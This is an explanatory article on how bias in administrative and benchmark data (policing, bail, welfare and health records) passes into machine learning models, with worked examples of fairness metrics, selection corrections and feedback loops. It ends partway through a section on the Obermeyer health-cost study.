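# Bias embedded in real-world datasets: what machine learning models learn from it, and why benchmark data can miss it

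## What do "implicit bias", "proxy" and "benchmark" mean here?

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from past examples. Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or a visit from an investigator. The examples usually come from their own files, which record the results of earlier decisions. If those decisions treated men and women differently, or Black and white applicants, a model can learn the difference along with the useful patterns in the data, even if nobody intends it to. Computer scientists have studied this problem steadily since about 2008, mostly under the name of fairness in machine learning. Much of their evidence comes from a few standard test datasets, or from data they made up for the purpose, which may or may not resemble a working bank's files.

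The groups discussed here share a *protected characteristic*, an attribute for which the law restricts treating people differently. These attributes vary by country and setting. The UK's Equality Act has nine, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024): race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lending, covers race, religion, sex and age, among others, but not disability.

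### One loan file, from application to decision

Most of the technical terms come up in an example from *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), which follows an invented loan model from start to finish. A bank gathers records on 1,000 people. Each record has some *inputs* (also called features), such as income, occupation, debt history and number of credit cards. It also has a *label*, which is whether the person paid back a past loan. The bank wants to predict this label for the next applicant. But the bank knows about repayment only for people it lent to, so applicants it turned away have no label. This problem is called *selective labels*.

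The team uses 600 of the records for training, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the 600 labels as closely as possible. It trains several versions and keeps the one that does best on another 100 records. After choosing that version, the team runs it on the last 300 records, the *held-out test set*, to estimate how well it will do on people who aren't in the data. The model's output is a score, say a 0.82 chance of repayment. The bank picks a threshold, and applicants who score above it get either the loan or a favourable recommendation to a loan officer, who may decide otherwise.

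The held-out test set comes from the same filing cabinet as the training set, so it can share the same biases. If staff chased and recorded late payments more zealously in one district than in another, the distortion is in both the 600 training records and the 300 test records, and the model scores well by reproducing it. A good test result is evidence that the model predicts the *recorded outcome*, but the bank cares about the *true outcome*, and the test doesn't measure how far the two differ.

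### Bias in a file, in a mind and in an estimate

The *implicit bias* of a dataset is a systematic distortion between groups that may be unintentional and that no column records. In one of Suresh and Guttag's examples, a company measures how well people work by counting errors at several factories. One factory has stricter monitoring, so more of its errors are recorded. Suppose that most of its workers also come from one ethnic minority. A model that learns from the counts will then rate members of that minority as worse workers, even though every entry is accurate, because the data don't include how strictly each factory was monitored.

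Psychologists also use "implicit bias" to describe people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home, but who may still distrust feedback from his female colleagues. The best-known instrument for detecting such bias is the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when "male" is on the same side of the screen as "career" than when it is with "family". Whether people are unaware of such biases is disputed. A manager like Frank could put bias into a personnel file through the appraisals he writes. But the bias in the factory's file did not depend on a manager like him, and testing every supervisor there would not change the file.

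Finally, in statistics, "bias" means systematic error, with no reference to groups. *Hidden Bias*, a short explainer from Google's PAIR research team, starts from the crude guess that students will get the same grades in college as in high school. This guess is usually too high because college grades tend to be lower. A model given both sets of grades corrects the error without any information about schools. The factory file has no second column that would allow this kind of correction.

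The record itself is only one source of harm. Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven between data collection and the use of a model, and note that the categories overlap.

| Source | What goes wrong | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe produces a harmful model | Numerical representations of words, learned from news and web text, associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
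| Representation bias | The sample has too few of some people or things | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | An input or label captures its object badly, or differently across groups | Police data contain arrests rather than crimes, and minority communities see more policing |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for which the same input means different things | General language tools misread tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where an aggressive-looking phrase may be a local rapper's lyric |
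| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens a gap | Training that protects privacy lowers accuracy on people who are rare in the data |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people on whom the model will operate | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a job it was not built for | Courts use scores for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

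Historical bias fits the definition of implicit bias awkwardly, because the records are accurate. If past employers underpaid a group, and its members now repay loans less often as a result, the bank's repayment data is still correct. Whether a model should act on that difference is partly a moral question, which checking the data cannot settle.

### Two things that go by the name of proxy

Writers on fairness use "proxy" both for an input that reveals a person's group and for an outcome that stands in for another outcome. Suresh and Guttag use it in the second sense, for any concrete measurement, whether feature or label, that stands in for an abstract idea, as a credit score does for creditworthiness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives examples of "proxy outcomes", such as graduation for academic success and hospital readmission for quality of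 care. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats this as a measurement problem, in which a set of assumptions connects observable data to the unobservable thing of interest.

The recorded outcome can differ from the true outcome, even for something like "default" on a loan. In the US credit data that the Federal Reserve published, a person counts as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on at least one account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new collection agency account. *Label bias* occurs when the error in a recorded outcome differs between groups.

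*Proxy* here means only an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected characteristic. Postcode is the textbook example. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan data with no column for skin colour. The system learns to use postcode to predict default. In a city where people of different ethnic backgrounds live in different districts, postcode carries much of the information that the bank left out.

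Some proxies are single variables, such as the first name on a CV, and others are combinations of variables. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender even though hardly any single website would. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending, also distinguishes simple from complex proxies. It reports that lenders often look for proxies by sorting their variables into green, yellow and red lists. These lists work well enough for single variables, but a combination of five green variables could still identify a group.

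Under such a broad definition, nearly every column in a loan file, including income, is a proxy to some degree, so calling a column a proxy is not in itself a criticism. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites a narrower definition from the Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome purely through its association with the group. Income would not normally count, since it affects repayment whoever earns it. Postcode is harder to classify, because a flood or a factory closure in a district also affects repayment there, whatever the residents' ethnicity.

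A second ambiguity is whether the model uses the proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes "postcode can serve as a proxy for race", which describes a correlation, from "the model uses postcode as a proxy for race", which describes how the model works. The first can be true even if the model ignores postcode. *Proxy use*, which has its own formal definition, refers to the second.

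### Records, benchmarks and synthetic data

*Administrative data* are records that an institution makes in the course of its work, such as arrests, hospital bills or benefit files, and that are later reused for training. Their main advantage is that they describe the people and decisions in question. However, they also reflect the institution's habits and purposes. For example, clerks enter hospital bills so that the hospital gets paid, not to provide data for a model of illness.

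A *benchmark* is a fixed dataset and task on which researchers compare methods or models. If two teams report results on the same records, differences in the data cannot explain why their results differ. Suresh and Guttag's loan team might try its model on a published set of US small-business loans for this reason. Many benchmarks began as administrative data, so the line between "real" and "benchmark" data is not sharp. The Federal Reserve's credit figures, for example, came from a credit-reporting agency's files before fairness researchers used them. To turn such files into a benchmark, somebody chooses the years, drops columns, deals with missing values and decides what counts as the label. The biases in the original data mostly remain, but knowledge of how they arose may be lost.

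*Synthetic data* come from a program or a model, so their maker can decide which biases they contain. The students in Google PAIR's explainer, for example, are simulated. Its makers gave the simulated college a sexist culture that lowered women's grades, and the model trained on those data predicted lower grades for women. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could be certain of the cause, which nobody can be with real data such as a bank's files. But a simulation contains only the mechanisms its maker thought of.

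### Measuring a difference between groups

In this example, 60 of 100 loan applicants from group A would repay, as would 40 of 100 from group B. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' *base rates*. The table, with invented figures, compares two models that treat group A the same way but differ in how they treat group B.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
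| Would repay | 60 | 40 | 20 points |
| **Model 1:** loans to repayers | 45 | 30 | |
| Loans to non-repayers | 5 | 5 | |
| Approval rate | 50% | 35% | **15 points** |
| Share of repayers who get a loan | 75% | 75% | **0** |
| **Model 2:** loans to repayers | 45 | 36 | |
| Loans to non-repayers | 5 | 14 | |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | **0** |
| Share of repayers who get a loan | 75% | 90% | **−15 points** |

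The *demographic parity difference* is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions: P(approve | A) − P(approve | B). Model 1 has a difference of 15 points and Model 2 has none. The *equal opportunity gap* is the same difference calculated only among the truly positive cases: P(approve | repays, A) − P(approve | repays, B). On this measure, Model 1 has no gap and Model 2 has a gap of 15 points in favour of group B. An auditor would therefore object to a different model depending on which measure they used.

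Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the second measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They had two objections to the first measure, demographic parity. It allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Model 2 does this to some extent, approving loans for 14 of the 60 people in group B who will not repay. Parity also rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. A model that made no mistakes would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, a gap of 20 points, which is larger than Model 1's.

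Parity also doesn't reliably help the smaller or poorer group. In a university admissions example from Google's online course *Fairness*, the model admits 20% of both the majority and the minority. But a larger share of the minority applicants are qualified, so 46% of qualified majority students get in and only 27% of qualified minority students. A model can satisfy both measures. In another example from the course, the model predicts a positive outcome for 25% of each group and correctly identifies a third of the truly positive cases in each.

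Hardt and colleagues' objections are strong if the outcome column can be trusted. But a "perfect" model is perfect only at matching that column, and under label bias the column's errors carry over into the equal opportunity gap. The invented table also includes what refused applicants would have done, which a real bank never finds out. The demographic parity difference needs no outcomes, which is a large part of its appeal to outside auditors.

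Both measures also leave out the inputs. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious", and they proved that two situations can have the same joint figures for decision, outcome and group but different causal structures, which people might judge differently. No such measure can show whether the decisions depended on postcode.

A score is *well calibrated* if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group. For example, about 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, in both group A and group B. When the groups' base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a well-calibrated score will generally not give them equal error rates.

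*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score separates two groups of people. For a loan repayment score, it is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure *proxy strength*, one trains a model to predict sex or race from the other inputs and takes its AUC. Weak inputs add up quickly. An input that follows a bell curve among both men and women, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, gives an AUC of only about 0.56 alone. If such inputs are independent of one another, 25 of them together reach 0.76, and 100 reach 0.92. Real inputs usually overlap in what they reveal, so the AUC rises more slowly in practice.

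## How do police, health and welfare records come to carry bias?

An administrative record usually begins with somebody's decision. An officer stops a pedestrian, a doctor refers a patient, or a caseworker picks a claim to check. People who were never stopped, referred or checked are missing from the file, and if race or sex influenced those decisions, the file is a poor basis for comparing groups. Staff can add further distortions when they fill in the record. Some outcomes stay unknown, and a model trained on the file may influence who is added to it next. Most of the measured examples come from American police records, because researchers have debated these problems at length for those records.

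### People who never enter the file

Suppose officers come across 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, which behave identically. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious, such as committing an assault, and officers stop all of them and use force on 20. Officers also stop 100 people from group B for something trivial, such as jaywalking, and use force on 4 of them, but they don't stop jaywalkers from group A.

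| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People officers encounter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious conduct | 100 | 100 |
| Force in those stops | 20 | 20 |
| Stops for trivial conduct | 0 | 100 |
| Force in those stops | 0 | 4 |
| **Force per stop** | **20%** | **12%** |
| **Force per encounter** | **2.0%** | **2.4%** |

Officers used force 24 times against group B and 20 times against group A. The police file holds only the stops, however, and an analyst who works from it finds force in 12% of group B's stops and 20% of group A's, and may conclude that officers are harsher on group A. Group B's rate is lower because its trivial stops added only four incidents of force but 96 peaceful stops. A model trained on this file to predict which stops turn violent would give members of group B lower scores, and it would do well on a held-out test set from the same file.

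In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) analyze encounters, meaning any sighting of a civilian by an officer, whether or not a stop follows. They sort encounters by what the officer would have done if the same encounter had involved a person of another race. In some the officer would stop anyone, in some only a minority civilian, and in some nobody. Records of stops of minority civilians mix the first two kinds, while records of stops of white civilians contain almost only the first. Because the records don't show which kind a given stop was, controlling for place and time of day doesn't fully separate them.

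Knox and colleagues applied this correction to New York police data that the economist Roland Fryer had analysed earlier. A direct comparison of stopped people suggests that officers handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race between 2003 and 2013. The correction raises that estimate to about 56,000. It also raises the estimated share of discriminatory cases among uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians from 10% to 39%.

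These corrected figures need several assumptions:

- Officers report every use of force.
- Officers never stop a white person in a scene where they would have let a minority person pass.
- Scenes in which officers would stop anyone are at least as likely to end in force as scenes in which they discriminate.
- Once the analyst controls for the recorded circumstances, officers meet white and minority civilians in comparable situations.

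Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is strong. They also had to take the share of minority stops that were discriminatory from earlier research, because it can't be calculated from the stop records. The direction of the correction therefore seems more secure than its size. A count of all encounters by race, the row of 1,000s in the invented table, would help most, but police departments don't keep one. Even that count would leave out an earlier decision to send more officers into minority neighbourhoods, which Knox and colleagues deliberately hold fixed.

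### Studying a later decision with the same file

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that this critique is too sweeping. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it came before the prosecutor learned the person's race. A researcher can therefore still ask the narrower question of whether the prosecutor would have decided differently about the people arrested if the reports had given another race.

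To measure discrimination in charging from records, a researcher needs a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call *subset ignorability*. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race on the file must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the file listed either race. In practice, the researcher must see nearly everything the prosecutor sees. Gaebler and colleagues tested their method on simulated cases. With the officer's report in the data, it recovered the true amount of discrimination in charging, however discriminatory the arrests were. When they removed the report, the method underestimated the discrimination.

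They also applied it to about 26,000 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. After adjustment, prosecutors charged Black people 0.8 percentage points less often than similar white people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points less to 0.2 points more. That is close to no difference, if the records contain everything that affected the prosecutors' decisions.

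If the invented police file had a column for seriousness, an analyst could answer this narrower question by comparing only the serious stops. Officers used force in 20% of those stops in each group, so the analyst would correctly conclude that officers treat the two groups alike once they have stopped them for something serious. But the comparison would leave out the four jaywalkers who met with force, because they have no counterparts in group A.

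In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox and colleagues responded to early drafts of the paper. They argued that subset ignorability holds in stop data only if separate biases cancel out exactly. If officers stop some minority civilians because of race but no white civilians for that reason, the assumption would require officers to be just as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault. Stop records don't reliably include how serious a scene looked to the officer, so an analyst can't simply adjust for it.

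The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Knox and colleagues quote an early draft as stating that the formal results held whether one person or two made the decisions. In a later version, Gaebler and colleagues describe police use of force as a challenging case, in which the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. Their method looks sound for a prosecutor's office with complete case files, and the critique looks right for force in stop records. Neither conclusion offers much reassurance to a team that trains a model on the charging data, because even if the prosecutors were perfectly fair, the data would include only people whom officers chose to arrest, described in those officers' words.

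### Estimating who is missing

Nobody counts the people whom officers could have arrested but didn't. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) estimated their racial make-up indirectly. Some officers make an arrest whenever they can, while others rarely do. If officers who work the same area at the same hours come across the same people, the people arrested by the strictest officers should resemble everyone at risk of arrest.

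Their data cover Chicago from 2012 to 2015 and Seattle from 2019 to 2022, with about 2.2 million shifts, just under 5,000 officers and 134,361 arrests. The shift records are essential because they show when an officer was at work and arrested nobody. Goncalves and colleagues calculated how many arrests each officer made per shift, adjusting for area, time of day and month, and used this as a measure of strictness. The Black share of arrestees fell steadily as officers got stricter, which means that lenient officers were more lenient towards people who weren't Black. Black people made up 56% of all arrestees but only about 49% of those arrested by the strictest 1% of officers, which is the estimate of the Black share of *potential arrestees*.

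The gap in force can then be corrected with the formula

corrected gap = observed gap + [1 − (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − s) / s)] × f

where s is the Black share of arrestees, p is the Black share of potential arrestees, and f is the rate of force against non-Black arrestees. The numbers are easier to follow than the symbols. Moving from 56% to 49% implies that a non-Black potential arrestee was only about 76% as likely to end up under arrest as a Black one. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people and about 2.85% of arrests of Black people, an observed gap of 0.55 points. But those non-Black arrestees came from a relatively larger pool of people at risk. Multiplying their 2.3% by 0.76 puts the two groups on the same footing and gives about 1.75%. The gap is then 1.1 points, twice as large as before.

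This method also relies on two assumptions: officers on the same assignment meet the same kinds of people, and some very strict officer would arrest anyone whom a colleague would arrest. Goncalves and colleagues tested the two assumptions together and found no evidence against them, which is reassuring but doesn't prove them. The size of the correction depends on how one identifies the strictest officers. Their most cautious version makes the gap about 40% larger than the raw gap, and their least cautious makes it about three times as large.

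Moreover, a potential arrestee is someone whom at least one officer would arrest, not necessarily someone who has committed a crime. If all of a city's officers, including the strictest, shared the same prejudice, the method could miss it. The paper offers some indirect evidence against such a shared prejudice. Among people whom only the strictest officers would arrest, it found no clear differences between Black and non-Black people in age, sex or type of offence.

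Correcting for selection doesn't always reveal hidden discrimination against the minority. Fryer found that Houston police were, if anything, less likely to shoot Black people than white people in comparable recorded encounters. Goncalves and colleagues recalculated this difference, assuming that selection in his data was as strong as in theirs. The difference shrank, but only one of six estimates changed sign, and it stayed close to zero.

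They suggest the same approach for medical referrals and for caseworkers' decisions in social services, where the same problem arises. Imagine a heart clinic whose doctors see only patients referred by general practitioners. If the practitioners refer men with mild chest pain but women only when the pain is severe, the women in the clinic's records will be sicker on average than the men. A model trained on these records may learn that being female raises the risk. It will have no data on the women the practitioners sent home, some of whom will have been ill. Comparing practitioners who refer nearly everyone with those who refer few would give some idea of who is missing.

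### What staff write down

Even when people do have a file, what it records about them depends on who fills it in. *Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data* (Kher, Lee and Hardin, 2025) examines 88 American datasets of traffic and pedestrian stops. It quotes bills from California, New York and Tennessee under which officers record the race and age they perceive, without requiring the person to state them. In Charlotte, North Carolina, drivers' recorded ages cluster at multiples of five, which suggests that officers were guessing. In Seattle's traffic-stop data, the driver's race is almost always blank.

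Blanks in police stop records only reduce precision if they fall at random, but they can hide bias if they follow a pattern. Officers fill in stop forms partly so that others can check on them, so an officer has little reason to be thorough about an embarrassing stop. Suppose that officers search 100 Black drivers and 100 white drivers, and find drugs or weapons on 20 of the Black drivers and 25 of the white drivers. A common check for bias, the *outcome test*, compares these hit rates. The lower rate for Black drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker grounds. But if officers leave race blank for 40 of the 80 Black drivers on whom they found nothing, an analyst who deletes incomplete rows gets a hit rate for Black drivers of 20 out of 60, or 33%, which suggests instead that officers search white drivers on weaker grounds.

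No one knows how often something like this happens, because finding out would require the missing entries. Kher and colleagues therefore tried a range of assumptions about the stops with no recorded race, and found that measures of bias can change fundamentally depending on which assumption is used. They also cite a review in which only 19 of 100 papers on traffic stops discussed missing data or recording rates. A team that deletes incomplete rows before training a model assumes, as the other 81 papers in effect did, that the missing data wouldn't change its results.

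Labels can also introduce bias, as when a health model is trained to predict the cost of care because the records contain no direct measure of illness.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge who sets bail decides whether a defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back for the hearing, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is the problem of selective labels, which also affects the bank's data because repayment outcomes are missing for applicants it turned away. The jailed defendants are still recorded in the data, unlike the pedestrians whom officers ignored, and only their outcomes are missing.

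A model trained on the released defendants may misjudge the rest. Judges see things in court that clerks don't record, such as a family that turns up and promises to help. Suppose judges release people with long criminal records only when they see something like this. The released people with long records will then do better than the detained people with long records would have done, so the model will underestimate the risk of releasing the detained people. If judges demand more such reassurance from one group than from another, the size of this error will differ between the groups.

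Welfare offices similarly decide which claims to investigate. In a hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups, with overpayments in 4% of both. Staff check 500 randomly chosen claims from group A and 2,000 from group B, and find 20 and 80 overpayments respectively. If the office's database codes every unchecked claim as "no problem", the recorded rates are 0.2% and 0.8%. Because of this label bias, a model would learn that members of group B are four times as likely to be overpaid, although the groups differ only in how often staff checked their claims.

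Training only on the checked claims would solve the problem in this example, because the rate is 4% in both samples. But this works only because the staff in the example chose claims at random. Real investigators follow tips and hunches, so the claims they check differ from the rest, and it's hard to predict which group will look worse as a result.

Differences in strictness can help again, because a lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of defendant whom a strict judge keeps in jail. Suppose a court assigns cases by rota, so that two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, and 60 of them (10%) miss their hearing. The lenient judge releases 900, and 135 of them (15%) miss it. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra 300 people account for 75 of the missed hearings, a rate of 25%.

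Outcomes are still missing for the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detains. If all of them would have attended their hearings, the overall rate of missed hearings is 13.5%, and if none would have, it is 23.5%. A still more lenient judge would narrow this range. Analysts can also extrapolate the trend across many judges to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. Goncalves and colleagues mention that economists had already used this kind of reasoning to study racial discrimination in bail. Calculating the rates separately for Black and white defendants shows whether judges detain lower-risk people from one group than from the other.

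The calculation fails if the judges are strict about different things. For example, one judge may be lenient about drugs and harsh about violence, and another the reverse. The extra people released by the judge who is more lenient overall are then not simply those the stricter judge would have detained. The calculation also fails if difficult cases tend to go to certain judges. A welfare office can address the problem more directly by checking a small random sample of all claims every year. This takes some staff time and bothers some honest people, but it gives the true rate for each group without any assumptions about strictness.

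Selection at one stage also carries over into the next, since only people who are arrested get a bail hearing. In earlier data from Philadelphia and Miami, Black arrestees were about 5 percentage points more likely than white arrestees to stay in jail before trial. Goncalves and colleagues calculated that the corrected gap would be about 17.5 points if arrests there were as selective as in Chicago and Seattle. They present this as an illustration, and the figure depends heavily on that assumption.

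### When predictions shape the next record

The problems so far would arise even if nobody used a model. When a department acts on a model's predictions, it can create a *feedback loop*, in which those predictions affect the data for the next model. Predictive policing software, for example, estimates where crime will happen from records of past crimes. Police patrol the places the software flags, see crimes there that they would otherwise have missed, and add them to the records used for the next day's forecast.

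Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for bias in police records from Oakland, California. They first compared the city's drug arrests in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived, which they made by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas, where most residents were non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

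Next, they fed the police records into a published algorithm by PredPol, a company that sold such software to police departments, and noted which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey implied that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Finally, they simulated the feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes recorded in a place each time the algorithm flagged it, and using the new total for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between flagged places and the rest grew over the year.

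The comparison depends on how accurate the estimate of drug use is. National survey answers may not fit Oakland, and HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary of the study for general readers, adds the assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live. Drug dealing may well be more concentrated than drug use. Still, a 200-fold difference leaves room for a lot of error. Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure in the simulated loop to show how the mechanism works, so it doesn't measure how strong the loop is in practice.

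In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled one officer patrolling two neighbourhoods. Their model represents the crime log as an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

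If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on the starting numbers and on luck in the early days, so the urn does not come to reflect the equal rates. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the share of patrols that go to B approaches 100% in the long run, because B gains slightly more balls per visit and more balls lead to more visits.

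The drift can be very slow, though. With rates this close, the log for B has to grow roughly 2,000-fold for the ratio of A's balls to B's to halve. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the system discards old incidents, as PredPol's did. In a simulation with Oakland figures, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Given the estimated rates of drug use, one neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over the simulated 1,000 days it ended up with all of them.

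That simulation counted only the crimes that officers discovered themselves. Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby, which limits the feedback loop. When reports count as much as discoveries and match the true crime rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the same Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols in the long run, slightly more than the correct 56.7%. In their simulations with PredPol's own algorithm, however, predictions swung widely from run to run, and the loop persisted even with many reports in the data. And reports may not match the true rate because, as Lum and Isaac point out, people who distrust the police may not call them.

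Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that changes only the data fed to the software. If 90% of patrols go to neighbourhood A and 10% to B, the department discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of the crimes that a full-time patrol would find there, and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9, also 9%. In the simulations this brought patrols close to the correct split. The method assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, so it would not correct for officers who overlook offences in one district that they would record in another.

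A PredPol representative responded that the company didn't forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to the Mic article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The mathematics partly supports this reply, since a feedback loop should be weaker for burglary or car theft, which victims usually report to the police. The reply doesn't apply to a department that uses similar software for drug crime or other offences that police mostly learn about when an officer sees them.

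There is little evidence from real deployments. Two years after the Oakland study, PredPol's founders published research on Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but human analysts often work from the same police records, as Lum and Isaac note, and could be caught in a similar loop. To measure the loop, a department would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what officers found there with what the software had predicted.

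## What does a model learn when the recorded outcome is not the real one?

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group commit an offence during a year. The police catch 60 of the offenders in group A but only 30 in group B. Everyone listed as an offender in the police file did offend, but the file has label bias because it misses more of group B's offenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
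|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders in the record | 60 | 30 |
| **Average score from a model that fits the record perfectly** | **6%** | **3%** |
| **True rate of offending** | **10%** | **10%** |

The model would look well calibrated to the team that built it, because about 6% of group A and 3% of group B also have a recorded offence in a held-out test set from the same file. A correct model, which would give everyone a score of 10%, would do worse on this test. Its average squared error against the record would be about 0.046, compared with 0.043 for a model that gave each group its recorded rate. Against true offending, the correct model would have the smaller error, 0.090 compared with 0.093. More data from the same file would make the team more confident in the wrong rates without correcting them.

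Fairness measures that use outcomes have the same problem. A far better model might flag exactly the 90 people the police catch. According to the record, it would identify every offender in both groups, so its equal opportunity gap would be zero. In reality, it would identify 60% of the offenders in group A and 30% of those in group B.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports that testing a model against flawed automatic outlines of structures on a scan misstates its true gap in accuracy between age groups. Researchers in medical imaging call this the "biased ruler" effect. They can measure it because experts can draw the correct outlines by hand, although this is slow. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers corrupted outlines on purpose, and in one dataset the measured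 accuracy barely changed as the corruption increased.

When the recorded outcome is wrong, the measured gap between groups can also look smaller but more statistically significant. *False Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers scored a model's outlines of neck bones in 76 images, first against experts' outlines and then against another model's. The overlap rose from about 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, because both models had learned partly from the same expert outlines. The gap between groups and the random variation both shrank, and the smaller gap now looked statistically significant.

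### Predicting cost instead of illness

In the police example, the error harms group A because a high score brings suspicion. When a high score brings help, the error harms the group whose outcomes are recorded too rarely. This happened with software that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. According to industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

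Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one such commercial product at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers usually see only a product's outputs, but this team had its inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records. The data, from 2013 to 2015, covered insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

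The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a reasonable label in some ways. Health has no single measure, while insurance claims record costs precisely. Sicker people cost more on average, and such programmes exist partly to save money. Using it was also standard practice, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

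By that standard, the software did well for both groups. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing." At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. These measurements depend less than a list of diagnoses does on what a doctor chooses to record.

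The two results are compatible because Black patients had annual costs $1,801 lower than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' behaviour. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they had a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, a model that accurately predicts spending under these conditions will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

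To estimate the effect on who gets help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They swapped the white patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This rise came from the swaps, which relied on patients' actual conditions, whereas a real model would have to predict them. Ragnedda and Ruiu instead attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

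Obermeyer and colleagues separately tested the effect of a new label. They trained three models on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

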